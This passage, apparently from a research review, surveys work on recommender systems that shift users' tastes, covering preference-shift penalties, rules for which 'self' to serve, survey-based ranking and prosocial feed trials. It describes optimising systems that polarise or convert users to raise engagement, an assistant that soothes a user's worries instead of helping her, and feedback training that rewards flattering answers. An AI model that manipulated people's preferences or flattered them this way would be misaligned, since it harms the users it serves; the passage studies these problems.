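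Kasirzadeh and Evans also simulated a recommender that showed 30 political posts, one after another, to users with different leanings. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side later. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and could reach 75%. With left-wing users, the recommender used roughly the first quarter of the posts to learn what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on, followed by left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It learned to exploit every type of user except the centrist. Because they had built the polarising effect into the simulated users, the result shows that a standard algorithm will find such an opportunity if one exists, but not how often real users present one.

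Kasirzadeh and Evans warn that an obvious remedy, rewarding the system only for items that suit the tastes a user had at the start, is no quick fix. If the user later became interested in politics through a friend, the system would keep recommending items for their old tastes. To avoid that, it has to separate the changes it caused from those that would have happened anyway.

### Staying close to safe shifts

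Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies forecast how a recommender will change its users' tastes before they release it. Their method uses records of what earlier recommenders offered and what people picked. A model estimates a user's current tastes from their history, then predicts their next pick using an assumed rule about how tastes lead to choices. It is trained by comparing its predictions with the actual picks. Engineers can then test a new recommender on simulated users. The recommender offers a list, the model picks an item, and the pick is added to the history. Engineers repeat this cycle to predict where users' tastes would end up.

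The forecast doesn't say whether a change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes and instead list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to do much harm. One is no change at all from the initial tastes. Another is the "natural" shift, which they define as the way a user's tastes would develop if the recommendations were random. They then measure how far a recommender takes people from a safe shift:

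D = Σ E[r(now) − r(safe)]

Here r(now) is the engagement an item produces given the user's current tastes, r(safe) is the engagement it would produce given the safe tastes, E is the expected value, and Σ sums over all the steps. For our viewer, a year of clips scores 2,920 by his tastes at each point but only 520 by his initial tastes, so D is 2,400. For documentaries, D is zero.

The training objective also includes the safe tastes:

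Score = Σ E[r(now) + ν₁ r(initial) + ν₂ r(natural)]

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much the safe tastes count. Suppose both weights are 1 and a random feed would leave the viewer's tastes as they are. Documentaries then score 3 × 1,560 = 4,680 and clips score 2,920 + 520 + 520 = 3,960, so the service shows documentaries. But the rule only penalizes the shift in tastes, so clips would win again if the viewer would watch more than 75 minutes of them a day once converted.

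Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose tastes were positions on a circle. They made users' choices more predictable in two regions of the circle, so that a recommender could increase engagement by moving users' tastes there. The table shows three of the recommenders they trained.

| Items scored by | One step ahead, no penalty | Long-term planning, no penalty | Long-term planning with penalty |
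|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the planning recommender drove users into one region and got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial tastes. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts but reduced engagement by about 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree.

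Those results assume that the engineers know exactly how tastes change. When the software had to learn this from records, the learned model estimated the unpenalised planner's combined score at 7.17, when it was really 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised recommender well ahead, with both its true and estimated scores at about 15. Such estimates might therefore be good enough for choosing between two recommenders, while making the worse one look less harmful than it is.

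The method has not been shown to work on real people, whose tastes also change with their beliefs about the world. It relies on an assumption about how people choose, although its estimates held up fairly well when Carroll and colleagues made that assumption slightly wrong. The model defines a "preference" as whatever explains a person's choices at the moment, so it would barely reflect a viewer's long-standing wish to watch fewer clips.

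### Which self should judge

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines which of a person's tastes a system should serve when those tastes change. Planning software usually treats the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and a reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them, written R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside situation. The person may then judge the same recommendation good in one state of mind and bad in another, and the designer has to decide which judgment counts.

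To apply this to the viewer, suppose that once converted he would watch only 5 minutes of documentaries a day. Treat the minutes each self would watch as that self's rating of a day's videos, which is crude but makes the rules easy to compare. Over 52 weeks, they give these results:

| Whose tastes count | Documentaries | Clips | What the service shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| His self at each moment | 1,560 | 2,920 | Clips |
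| His final self | 1,560 | 3,120 | Clips |
| His initial self | 1,560 | 520 | Documentaries |
| The self he would have been without the service | 1,560 | 520 | Documentaries |
| His present self, looking one week ahead | 30 | 10 | Documentaries |
| His self at each moment, with no influence on tastes allowed | 1,560 | Forbidden | Documentaries |
| All the selves he could become, who must agree | Default | Initial self objects | Documentaries |

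The table assumes that he would watch documentaries by default. Carroll and colleagues also consider an eighth rule, under which the designer declares one self to be the right judge, and this works if the designer picks well.

Reinforcement learning recommenders come closest to the first rule, because each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment. The final-self rule allows even more influence, since it ignores the initial self. Carroll and colleagues think this rule resembles the usual way of training chat assistants, in which people compare finished answers. People may prefer an answer that flatters or persuades them even if they would have disapproved of it beforehand.

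Judging by the initial self protects viewers, but it can also trap them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy videos but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. If a service first records his tastes after he has become one, it will keep showing him the videos and try to win him back if he loses interest. Asking him again may not help, because he will still say he wants the videos while he is a conspiracy theorist.

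The initial-self rule doesn't even prevent influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet, though being one wouldn't make him happy. An assistant following the rule persuades him to become one. He hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have wanted it to.

The agreement rule, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, avoids choosing between selves. A strategy π qualifies only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as the system doing nothing:

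EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by the self θ, and π_noop is the strategy of doing nothing. The system picks a qualifying strategy that can't be improved for any self without making it worse for another. This rule allows influence that every self the person might become would welcome. Such influence seems to be rare, since the rule selects the default action in four of the five examples that Carroll and colleagues work through.

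### The same numbers with jazz

The viewer's numbers could also describe a music listener who plays 30 minutes a day when given hip-hop, but turns jazz off after 10 minutes. After four weeks of jazz they love it, and would play 60 minutes of it a day but only 5 minutes of hip-hop. Most people would be glad for this listener, but because the numbers are the same, every rule in the table gives the same result as it did for the viewer. The five rules that kept the viewer away from outrage clips would keep the listener away from jazz, as would the safe-shift penalty, and the remaining two rules allow both the clips and the jazz.

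Carroll and colleagues make this point with a second example that is mathematically identical to Bob's. When Diana is tired, she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she is exercising, she is glad of the nudges and thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is tired. Someone who wants to favor Bob's original preferences but Diana's energetic ones can't do both with one formula. A designer could use different rules for conspiracy videos and exercise, but a general feed covers thousands of subjects, and nobody can sort all the possible changes in advance.

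Music recommendations can have effects like those in the jazz example. In *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, Porcaro (2022) sent daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks to 110 people in southern Europe who had not known or liked the genre much. They became more open to listening to it, and the recommendations may also have weakened the stereotypes they associated with it. A service that considered only their initial tastes would have had little reason to recommend the music. But these listeners had joined a study, which makes the change easier to accept than one a company produces without asking.

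Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to serve people whose wants change. A friend who lends someone a jazz record usually knows more about them than how long they listen.

### Five constraints on influence

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes giving the system some of that knowledge. It divides a person's preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also represents beliefs separately from preferences, and the interface separately from the algorithm's choices. An auditor could then ask whether a viewer's taste for clips came from the ranking or from autoplay.

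In this framework, the system tries to increase its estimate of the person's well-being, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences. The term usually refers to a person's own wishes about their preferences, but here the designers choose the constraints and the limits, so a user might not share them.

| Constraint | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
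| Inner coherence | Σ γᵗ D_coh(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε_coh | Total conflict between the layers stays within a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl | Looking back from the end, the person is not too dissatisfied with what happened |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t, where Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ]) | Preferences stay close to where a baseline strategy would have taken them |
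| Epistemic integrity | E[ℰ(bₜ₊₁)] ≤ ℰ(bₜ) | Factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference are not expected to grow |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | None given | The less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it keeps their options open |

In the formulas, θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, sₜ is the situation and the person's beliefs, bₜ is one of those beliefs, and τ is the course of events up to the end, T. The two Ds measure conflict and dissatisfaction, d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, and ℰ measures error. The strategy under test is π and the baseline is π₀. Someone has to set the limits ε_coh, ε_refl, B and δ_max.

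Inner coherence distinguishes the two examples best. Suppose the viewer is committed to being well informed, and would choose documentaries 90% of the time if he acted on that commitment alone. Kanwal and Tran suggest measuring the disagreement between layers of preference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 bits when the layers lead to identical choices to 1 bit when their choices never overlap. If he acted only on his short-term wants, he would at first choose documentaries 75% of the time, which gives a divergence of about 0.03 bits. After the shift he would choose clips 90% of the time, and the divergence rises to 0.53 bits. With one measurement a week and no discounting, the conflict adds up to about 26 bits over a year of clips and 1.5 bits over a year of documentaries. If the listener has no deeper commitment to any kind of music, learning to love jazz creates no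 conflict. A limit of 10 bits would then block the shift to clips and permit the shift to jazz.

However, software could also remove the viewer's conflict by persuading him that being well informed doesn't matter. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues describes a similar case. Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily, and it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. She ends up eating fast food contentedly, with no conflict between her layers.

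Reflective endorsement should catch some of these cases, but like the final-self rule, it leaves the final judgment to the person the system has produced. The result also depends on when the user is asked. After three weeks the listener would say the jazz had been a waste of time, but after a year they would be delighted. The viewer might be equally pleased with his clips by then, unless he still wants to be well informed.

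Bounded influence can't distinguish the clips from the jazz. If we measure taste by the share of time each person would give the newer item, both go from 25% (10 minutes out of 40) to 92% (60 out of 65). That gap of 0.67 a week adds up to about 32 over 48 weeks, so any budget below 32 blocks both. Adding up the weeks also means that a lasting love of jazz uses more of the budget than a brief craze.

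The formula for bounded influence has two other weaknesses. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline. A sudden jump just short of the limit would be allowed, and a slow drift would eventually exceed it. The formula also compares average preferences. Suppose engineers estimate the averages over many users and measure political views on a scale from −1 to 1. A feed that pushed half of its moderate users to each extreme would leave the average at 0, so it would appear to have had no influence.

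Epistemic integrity works well when the outrage depends on false beliefs. Suppose the viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that violent crime rose in his city last year, when it fell. His error is 0.09 by the Brier score, which squares the gap between a stated probability and the truth. If the clips raise his estimate to 80%, his error becomes 0.64 and the feed breaks the rule. This can happen even if every clip shows a real crime, because the selection misleads him. The rule allows jazz, which gives the listener no false beliefs of this kind, but it would also allow clips of celebrities quarrelling, which might take up just as much of the viewer's evening.

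Kanwal and Tran describe empowerment only in words. They start from the information-theoretic measure of how much people's actions determine what happens next, and say it would have to cover beliefs and preferences too. While the system is unsure what our two users want, empowerment favours a mixed feed for both, such as hip-hop with some jazz. Somebody would still have to find out how many outrage clips a mixed feed can contain before it starts to convert people.

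The framework is a sketch that leaves open how to define the layers, how to measure disagreement between them, and where to set each limit. Its strength is that coherence and epistemic integrity take into account what a person cares about and believes, which the rules based on minutes leave out. A company that collected such detailed information could also use it to manipulate people more effectively.

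### The choice of baseline

Several of these rules compare a recommender with what would have happened otherwise, and the result can depend heavily on which alternative is used. A random feed isn't neutral, since users who got random recommendations in the simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues also drifted away from their initial tastes. If nine out of ten videos in a service's library were outrage clips, random recommendations alone might convert our viewer, and the conversion would count as natural under a rule that used them as the baseline.

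The agreement rule gives a company another way to get the result it wants, because the company can choose the baseline. Suppose its service already shows outrage clips and the company declares the existing feed to be the baseline. Switching to documentaries would then need the approval of the converted self. He rates a year of clips at 3,120 and a year of documentaries at 260, so he would object and the rule would block the switch.

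Researchers can observe one baseline directly by getting people to leave a service. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 US election became less politically polarised but also consumed less news. Deactivation removed everything on Facebook, including messages from friends, so the study can't isolate the effect of the ranking. To do that, researchers would have to give another group the same posts in a different order.

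A no-intervention baseline is sometimes the wrong standard. A maths tutor is supposed to change a pupil's interests and abilities, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI tutor with a human one. They also accept that the no-intervention baseline is unsuitable for someone with an addiction, whose preferences may get worse if nobody steps in. For a feed, it would be sensible to publish results against more than one baseline, since a shift that is large against all of them is harder to dismiss.

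### Preferences that nobody can observe

All of the formulas require knowing what people want, which is often unclear from viewing records. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine a student who clicks on three articles about university politics only because friends appear in the photographs. If the student later ignores an article about national politics, the software may infer a change in a taste the student never had.

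Asking people directly doesn't remove the problem, because their answers to the same question vary. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They analyzed answers from 404 participants who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

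Some participants seemed to simplify their reasoning as the study went on, taking fewer facts about the patients into account. Others varied with no clear pattern, perhaps because they were tired or inattentive. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow the first kind of change if it reflects better judgment, but ignore noise. Their models of what people would choose made 5% to 16% more errors for the unstable participants than for the stable ones. People may be more or less consistent when choosing videos than when deciding who gets a kidney, so these figures don't apply directly to a feed.

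The study's design suggests a useful check. A service could ask a sample of users the same question twice in one evening and again three months later. If 15% contradict themselves within the evening and 18% after three months, most of the apparent shift is noise. If 40% contradict themselves after three months, some users' preferences have probably changed. The service would still need a comparison group with a different feed to find out whether its recommendations caused the change.

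### Whether planning less far ahead solves the problem

Companies could protect the viewer by limiting the software to planning one week ahead. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, find that a longer horizon lets the software discover kinds of influence that take many steps. It also gives the software time to make up for what it loses while influencing someone, as with the four unprofitable weeks of clips. But a longer horizon can reveal harm that a short one hides.

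They prove a general version of the second effect for a simplified case in which a person has two possible tastes and can't return to the first. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, software that judges by current tastes and plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Our viewer meets this condition because 60 minutes is more than 30.

The third effect is why short horizons aren't always safe. A misleading headline gets a click today but makes the reader trust the service less tomorrow. Software that optimizes only for today's clicks will keep choosing such headlines, while software with a longer horizon can learn to avoid them.

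Software that doesn't plan can also shift tastes by accident. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analysed a contextual bandit, an algorithm used to recommend news and music. It learns from the response to each recommendation and assumes that tastes are fixed. In their model, users' tastes move towards whatever the algorithm recommends. Under certain conditions it can still learn what people like, but it changes their tastes as it learns. The more it relies on items that have already done well, instead of trying others, the more it can polarise its users. This is a mathematical result about simplified users, and it would be weaker for people who get bored of seeing the same thing.

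A short planning horizon also doesn't help someone whose taste has already shifted. If the viewer came to like outrage clips on another app, software that plans one week ahead would compare 60 minutes of clips with 5 minutes of documentaries and keep recommending clips.

A single planning horizon may not suit a whole service. Planning six weeks ahead or less keeps the system from converting the viewer. But misleading headlines on the same service might increase total viewing for ten weeks, until readers lose trust and the losses overtake the gains. The system would have to plan more than ten weeks ahead to reject the headlines, and at that horizon it would also gain from converting the viewer.

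## Ranking by what users value on reflection

Converting the viewer to outrage clips raises the software's reward only because the company bases that reward on minutes of viewing. The company could keep the same software and change the reward. A recommender already adds up predictions of many responses, so it can easily include one more, such as whether the viewer will say next week that he was glad to have watched a video. Collecting answers that reflect what people value is harder, and so is finding out whether ranking by them helps anyone.

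### From an ideal to a survey question

*Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (Vendrov and Nixon, 2019) made an early case that recommenders should serve a user's "extrapolated volition", meaning what the user would want to do if they had more information and more time to deliberate. Nobody can observe that, so the paper suggested ways to approximate it. Once a month, for example, a service could show people how they had divided their time between politics, sport, entertainment and education, ask how they would ideally divide it, and adjust the feed. A user could also name a long-term goal, such as getting fitter, and the service would slightly favour videos that might help.

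Vendrov and Nixon also estimated that people spent 2.4 billion hours a day on such services, or 100 million years every year. If better recommendations improved that time by 1%, the gain would be worth about a million years of healthy life annually. The 1% was a guess, and Vendrov expressed "very low confidence" that the figures meant anything.

The synthesis by Stray and colleagues is more practical and describes how a company can build a value, such as political diversity, into a working recommender. Engineers study how earlier attempts went wrong, choose a metric, change the ranking and test the new ranking on a small group of users. If the company adopts the change, it sets a guardrail, a limit on how far later changes may lower the metric. Otherwise a team working on watch time could undo the improvement without noticing. The metric can be a prediction of how users would answer a survey,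 a method that Stray and colleagues describe as common in industry but little discussed.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) puts more weight on hindsight. It describes a feed that would engage people in the moment and that they would still be glad to have viewed weeks later. The system would ask users to rate items a few days after seeing them. It would learn which items led to worthwhile browsing, which led to things that felt empty, and when people would rather have done chores or napped. Users could also type requests, such as for something light. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note. Penn Engineering's *System 2 Recommenders* (2025) proposes a university programme to build prototypes and data sets for a similar purpose.

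The target has become easier to measure but less ambitious. Extrapolated volition is what a user would want after thinking it through with all the facts, while a delayed rating records only what the user says about a video a few days after watching it.

### Predicting the answers of people nobody asked

Suppose the users of a video service watch 100 million videos a day. After one viewing in 10,000, the service asks "Was this video worth your time?" One person in ten replies, so the service gets 1,000 answers a day. It would ask a user who watches 14 videos an evening only about once every two years, which is too rarely to learn her tastes from her own replies.

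Instead, the service trains a model on everybody's answers. The model learns which factors tend to accompany a yes or a no, such as the topic, the person's history, and the service's existing predictions about watching and sharing. It might learn that people who replay a crash clip and then close the app rarely say the clip was worth their time. It can then predict an answer for someone who has never given one, and the service includes that prediction in the video's score, as it did for the guitar lesson and the celebrity feud.

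These predictions can be poor. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop where academics and staff from seven large platforms shared what they knew. Five of the platforms already used such surveys. One of them reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation (0.2 squared). Accuracy also differed by subject, so a model that worked for cat videos might not work for politics.

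A weak prediction can still improve a feed because the feed makes many choices. Suppose a service picks the ten videos with the highest predicted approval out of 500. If the predictions follow a bell curve, the predicted approval of those ten averages 2.4 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread) above the mean. If predicted and actual approval have a correlation of 0.2, the videos' actual approval would average 0.2 × 2.4, or about 0.5 SD above the mean. The service would get a fifth of the gain from perfect predictions, even though its prediction for any single video would be nearly worthless.

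Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives the most detailed recent figures from a platform. Meta asks a random sample of viewers of Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, to rate how well a video matches their interests from 1 to 5, and trains a small model to predict whether the rating will be high or low. When Meta's older rules labelled a video a match, viewers agreed 48% of the time. With the new model they agreed 63% of the time, and the model found 66% of the real matches, up from 45%. Meta then gave videos with high predicted ratings a modest boost and tested the change on more than 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Users also saw more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular.

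This is good evidence that a company can listen to its users without losing their attention, but weaker evidence that the users were better off. Meta judged the new ranking partly by the survey it had trained the model to predict, so higher ratings were likely. The survey question also measured interest rather than value. The woman with the recipes might well agree that crash videos match her interests, since she finds it hard to look away.

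### What each kind of answer misses

People who answer surveys aren't typical users. Suppose half of a service's viewers are heavy users, who answer 4% of surveys and call 80% of videos worth their time. The other half are light users, who answer 1% and approve of 40%. Then 72% of the answers are positive, compared with 60% if everyone had answered. The service can correct this by counting each light user's answer four times. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues made a similar correction for age, region, activity and time on the platform. They also asked about videos that people had skipped, so that the answers wouldn't cover only videos people had chosen to watch. But a company can't correct for traits it doesn't record, such as loneliness, which may affect who replies.

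Wording also affects survey answers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and on five-point scales it is hard to get any answer except 4 or 5. YouTube once dealt with this by offering four favourable options and one unfavourable one, "not good".

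A company can also choose a question whose answers support what it already plans to do. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. By this account, users appeared to be choosing what to demote, but the company had largely decided already. Stray and colleagues argue that two metrics that give the same results are not interchangeable if people would accept only one of them as legitimate.

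Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions on a large video feed, with at least 58,000 answers to each from 18 countries. They asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, whether it matched the viewer's interests, and how likely the viewer was to return to the platform for more posts like it. Answers to the last question best predicted whether people came back the next day. In a 14-day trial, ranking videos by predicted answers to that question increased engagement and retention, the share of users who keep returning.

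That is useful to Meta, but the question asks people to predict their behaviour, not to judge it. The woman with the recipes could truthfully reply that she is very likely to come back for crash videos, and wish that she weren't. The likelihood of returning did correlate with "worth your time", at 0.63. But the correlation was weaker for subjects such as celebrities and fashion (0.51) than for learning and do-it-yourself videos (0.69), and celebrity videos are where one might most expect people to return for things they don't value.

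Asking a few days later gives an impulse time to fade and can also reveal consequences, such as whether the woman ever cooked the dish. But by then she will have forgotten most of the 14 videos and will tend to remember the striking ones. Forethought accepts that people may be bad at judging in retrospect which items were useful to them. It suggests interviewing a small number of willing users in depth and training a model to predict their judgments from data that is easier to collect. People who volunteer for long interviews about their viewing habits are probably more reflective than other users, so the model might predict what a reflective minority would approve of.

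Language models can avoid the shortage of answers by scoring every post against a company's or user's description of what the feed should favour. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) describes a browser extension that re-ranks a person's feed according to the values they report. The team that made it also surveyed 715 X users about their values. Ziv Epstein, who led the study, warns that such feeds might do little more than echo people's tastes.

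A post can match a person's values without being one they would be glad to have read. Someone who values humility, for example, may not want to read about it every morning. Language models also have biases, and a model that reads only text will misjudge a post whose meaning depends on a picture.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a 2025 journal article by Smitha Milli and colleagues, examines what would change if Twitter ranked tweets by users' stated preferences. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order,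 rated the emotions in each one, and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

| What participants reported | Algorithm's tweets compared with latest tweets (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards an opposing political group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
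| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.75 SD means that a random political tweet picked by the algorithm would be angrier than a random one from the chronological list about 70% of the time. Participants' preferences were much less one-sided. They slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, and the algorithm did worse than the chronological list only on politics. The audit is therefore stronger evidence against how engagement ranking handles political posts than against engagement ranking in general.

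The researchers then built a third timeline for each person. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly 20 tweets. These tweets expressed less anger, less partisanship and more happiness than the ones the algorithm selected.

However, nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The timeline contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. A Democrat who rejects every Republican tweet, polite or rude, and welcomes jokes about Republicans would get this kind of feed. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between those who read this timeline and those who read the algorithm's selection.

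With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they instead favoured the less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

Milli and colleagues describe the third timeline as exploratory. They could choose from only about 20 tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, while a platform could search thousands of posts for civil ones from the other side. Nobody used the third timeline for even a week, so the audit can't show whether people would keep using it. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

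### Satisfied users and a less hostile society

Stray and colleagues point out that society may suffer if designers consider only the well-being of individuals. What is good for individuals and what is good for society don't always conflict. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users were predicted to call them "worth your time" reduced views of misinformation by 12%, according to Cunningham and colleagues. But users can also favour their own side when they say which posts they approve of, so some researchers have tested rankings that aim directly at social effects.

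Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move polarising posts down people's X feeds for ten days. They measured the result with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate from 0 to 100 how warmly they feel towards a party. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that polarisation fell by the equivalent of 2.1 degrees. They then ran a much longer trial.

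That trial followed 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election. An extension changed what they saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, using one of five rankings, while a control group kept the normal feeds:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage.
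- A third replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected average supporters of both parties to value.
- The last added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political leanings.

Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 degrees. That gap has been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change undid roughly two and a half years of growth. But the effect was tiny, as a broader index of polarisation fell by only 0.027 SD. At that size, a random participant with an altered feed would be less polarised than a random participant without one about 50.8% of the time.

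The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance and found significant effects on three. With ten independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. The fall in polarisation passed only the usual 5% threshold, but it is more believable because all five rankings moved the index in the same direction and Piccardi's team had found something similar. The extension worked only on desktop computers, though most people use social media on their phones, so a platform that made the same change everywhere might have a larger effect. The trial found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for political violence.

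Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. Although adding news worsened users' experience, it was one of only two rankings that significantly reduced polarisation on their own. The other promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. It reduced polarisation by 0.042 SD without significantly worsening users' experience, which makes it the most promising of the five. Across all five rankings, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on X rose by 0.32 minutes.

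A field experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) also suggests that a redesigned feed can reduce people's exposure to toxic content without spoiling their enjoyment. For two months, the researchers compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and their redesigned feed, which favoured constructive dialogue and reduced the reach of toxic posts and of the most prolific posters.

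The researchers behind these social rankings decided what counted as constructive without asking users what they valued. Stray, Baker and colleagues say that designing algorithms to shift such attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions. Participants became cooler towards their own party, for example, and some might have objected to that. A platform could ask people beforehand whether they want a feed that makes them less hostile, but some would have good reasons to refuse. Vendrov and Nixon warned that a system built to reduce anger could suppress fully warranted anger, such as anger at the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina.

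### Checking the result over months

If people value a feed on reflection, they should keep coming back to it, so companies check new rankings against retention. In the two-minds model of the user, the reflective side decides whether to open the app. But people also return out of habit, and retention is misleading if companies measure it too soon.

Experiments that decide whether to launch a feature usually run for one or two weeks. When YouTube reduced the ranking of videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse for a random group of users and removed many of the ranking terms that push down clickbait and other low-quality posts. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A company that trusted a two-week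 test would have made the wrong choice in both cases. Stray and colleagues say that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change, so the 14-day trial of the question about returning is weak evidence of lasting effects.

Well-being is even harder to measure. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as life satisfaction by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. Researchers need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD, and about 39,000 for a difference of 0.02 SD. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a ranking meant to encourage "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general well-being.

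Despite such results, ranking may still affect how people's lives go. A 1% change on average might be a 10% change for a tenth of users, as Cunningham and colleagues note, and an experiment on individuals can't measure what happens when everyone's feed changes at once. Narrower measures change more readily. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, though general well-being did not change. So far, the trials support the claim that surveys can give people feeds they rate more highly, but not that those feeds make people happier with their lives.

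### Ideals, and approval as a target

Many people answer surveys as the person they would like to be. A man may say he wants documentaries but watch comedy every night. A feed of documentaries would match his answer, but he would probably stop opening the app.

The service can partly fix this by asking the user about a particular video after he has seen it, rather than about documentaries in general. It can also multiply the predicted chance that he will watch a video by the predicted chance that he will approve of it after watching, which gives the chance that he will do both.

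| Video | Chance he watches | Chance he approves, if he watches | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Comedy | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| Car crash | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

Comedy ranks well ahead. This rule protects him from both his impulses and his pretensions, but it would fail someone trying to get into opera who skips most of the arias at first.

Ranking by what users value on reflection won't always make feeds less divisive, because some people may still want divisive posts after thinking about it. Milli and colleagues raised this possibility before they analysed their results. A company that ranks this way would have to show those people divisive posts or admit that it is pursuing another goal.

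People who make videos will also learn what the ranking rewards. Suppose viewers approve of 70% of videos whose titles promise to teach them something in five minutes, and of 50% of the rest. The model learns to favour such titles, so creators put them on everything, and approval of these videos falls to 45%. The model keeps predicting 70% until it has been trained on enough new answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its meaning once people know that decisions depend on it. The service can catch the problem by continuing to survey people at random and comparing predictions with answers, especially for the videos it ranks highest. Random surveys are also harder to rig than likes, because a creator can't choose who receives the question.

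The company itself might misuse the predictions. Vendrov and Nixon point out that software that can reduce anger can also increase it, and that a system that has information about people's long-term goals can more easily insinuate itself into their lives.

Software that plans ahead could also increase approval by changing a viewer's tastes, as it did to increase viewing time. If the company rewarded it for the total number of favourable answers over a year, it might shift his tastes toward outrage clips if that made him easier to please. Predicting his answer to one video at a time removes that incentive, but if his tastes drifted anyway, a model trained on his newest answers would recommend videos to match.

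## Controls that let users change their recommendations

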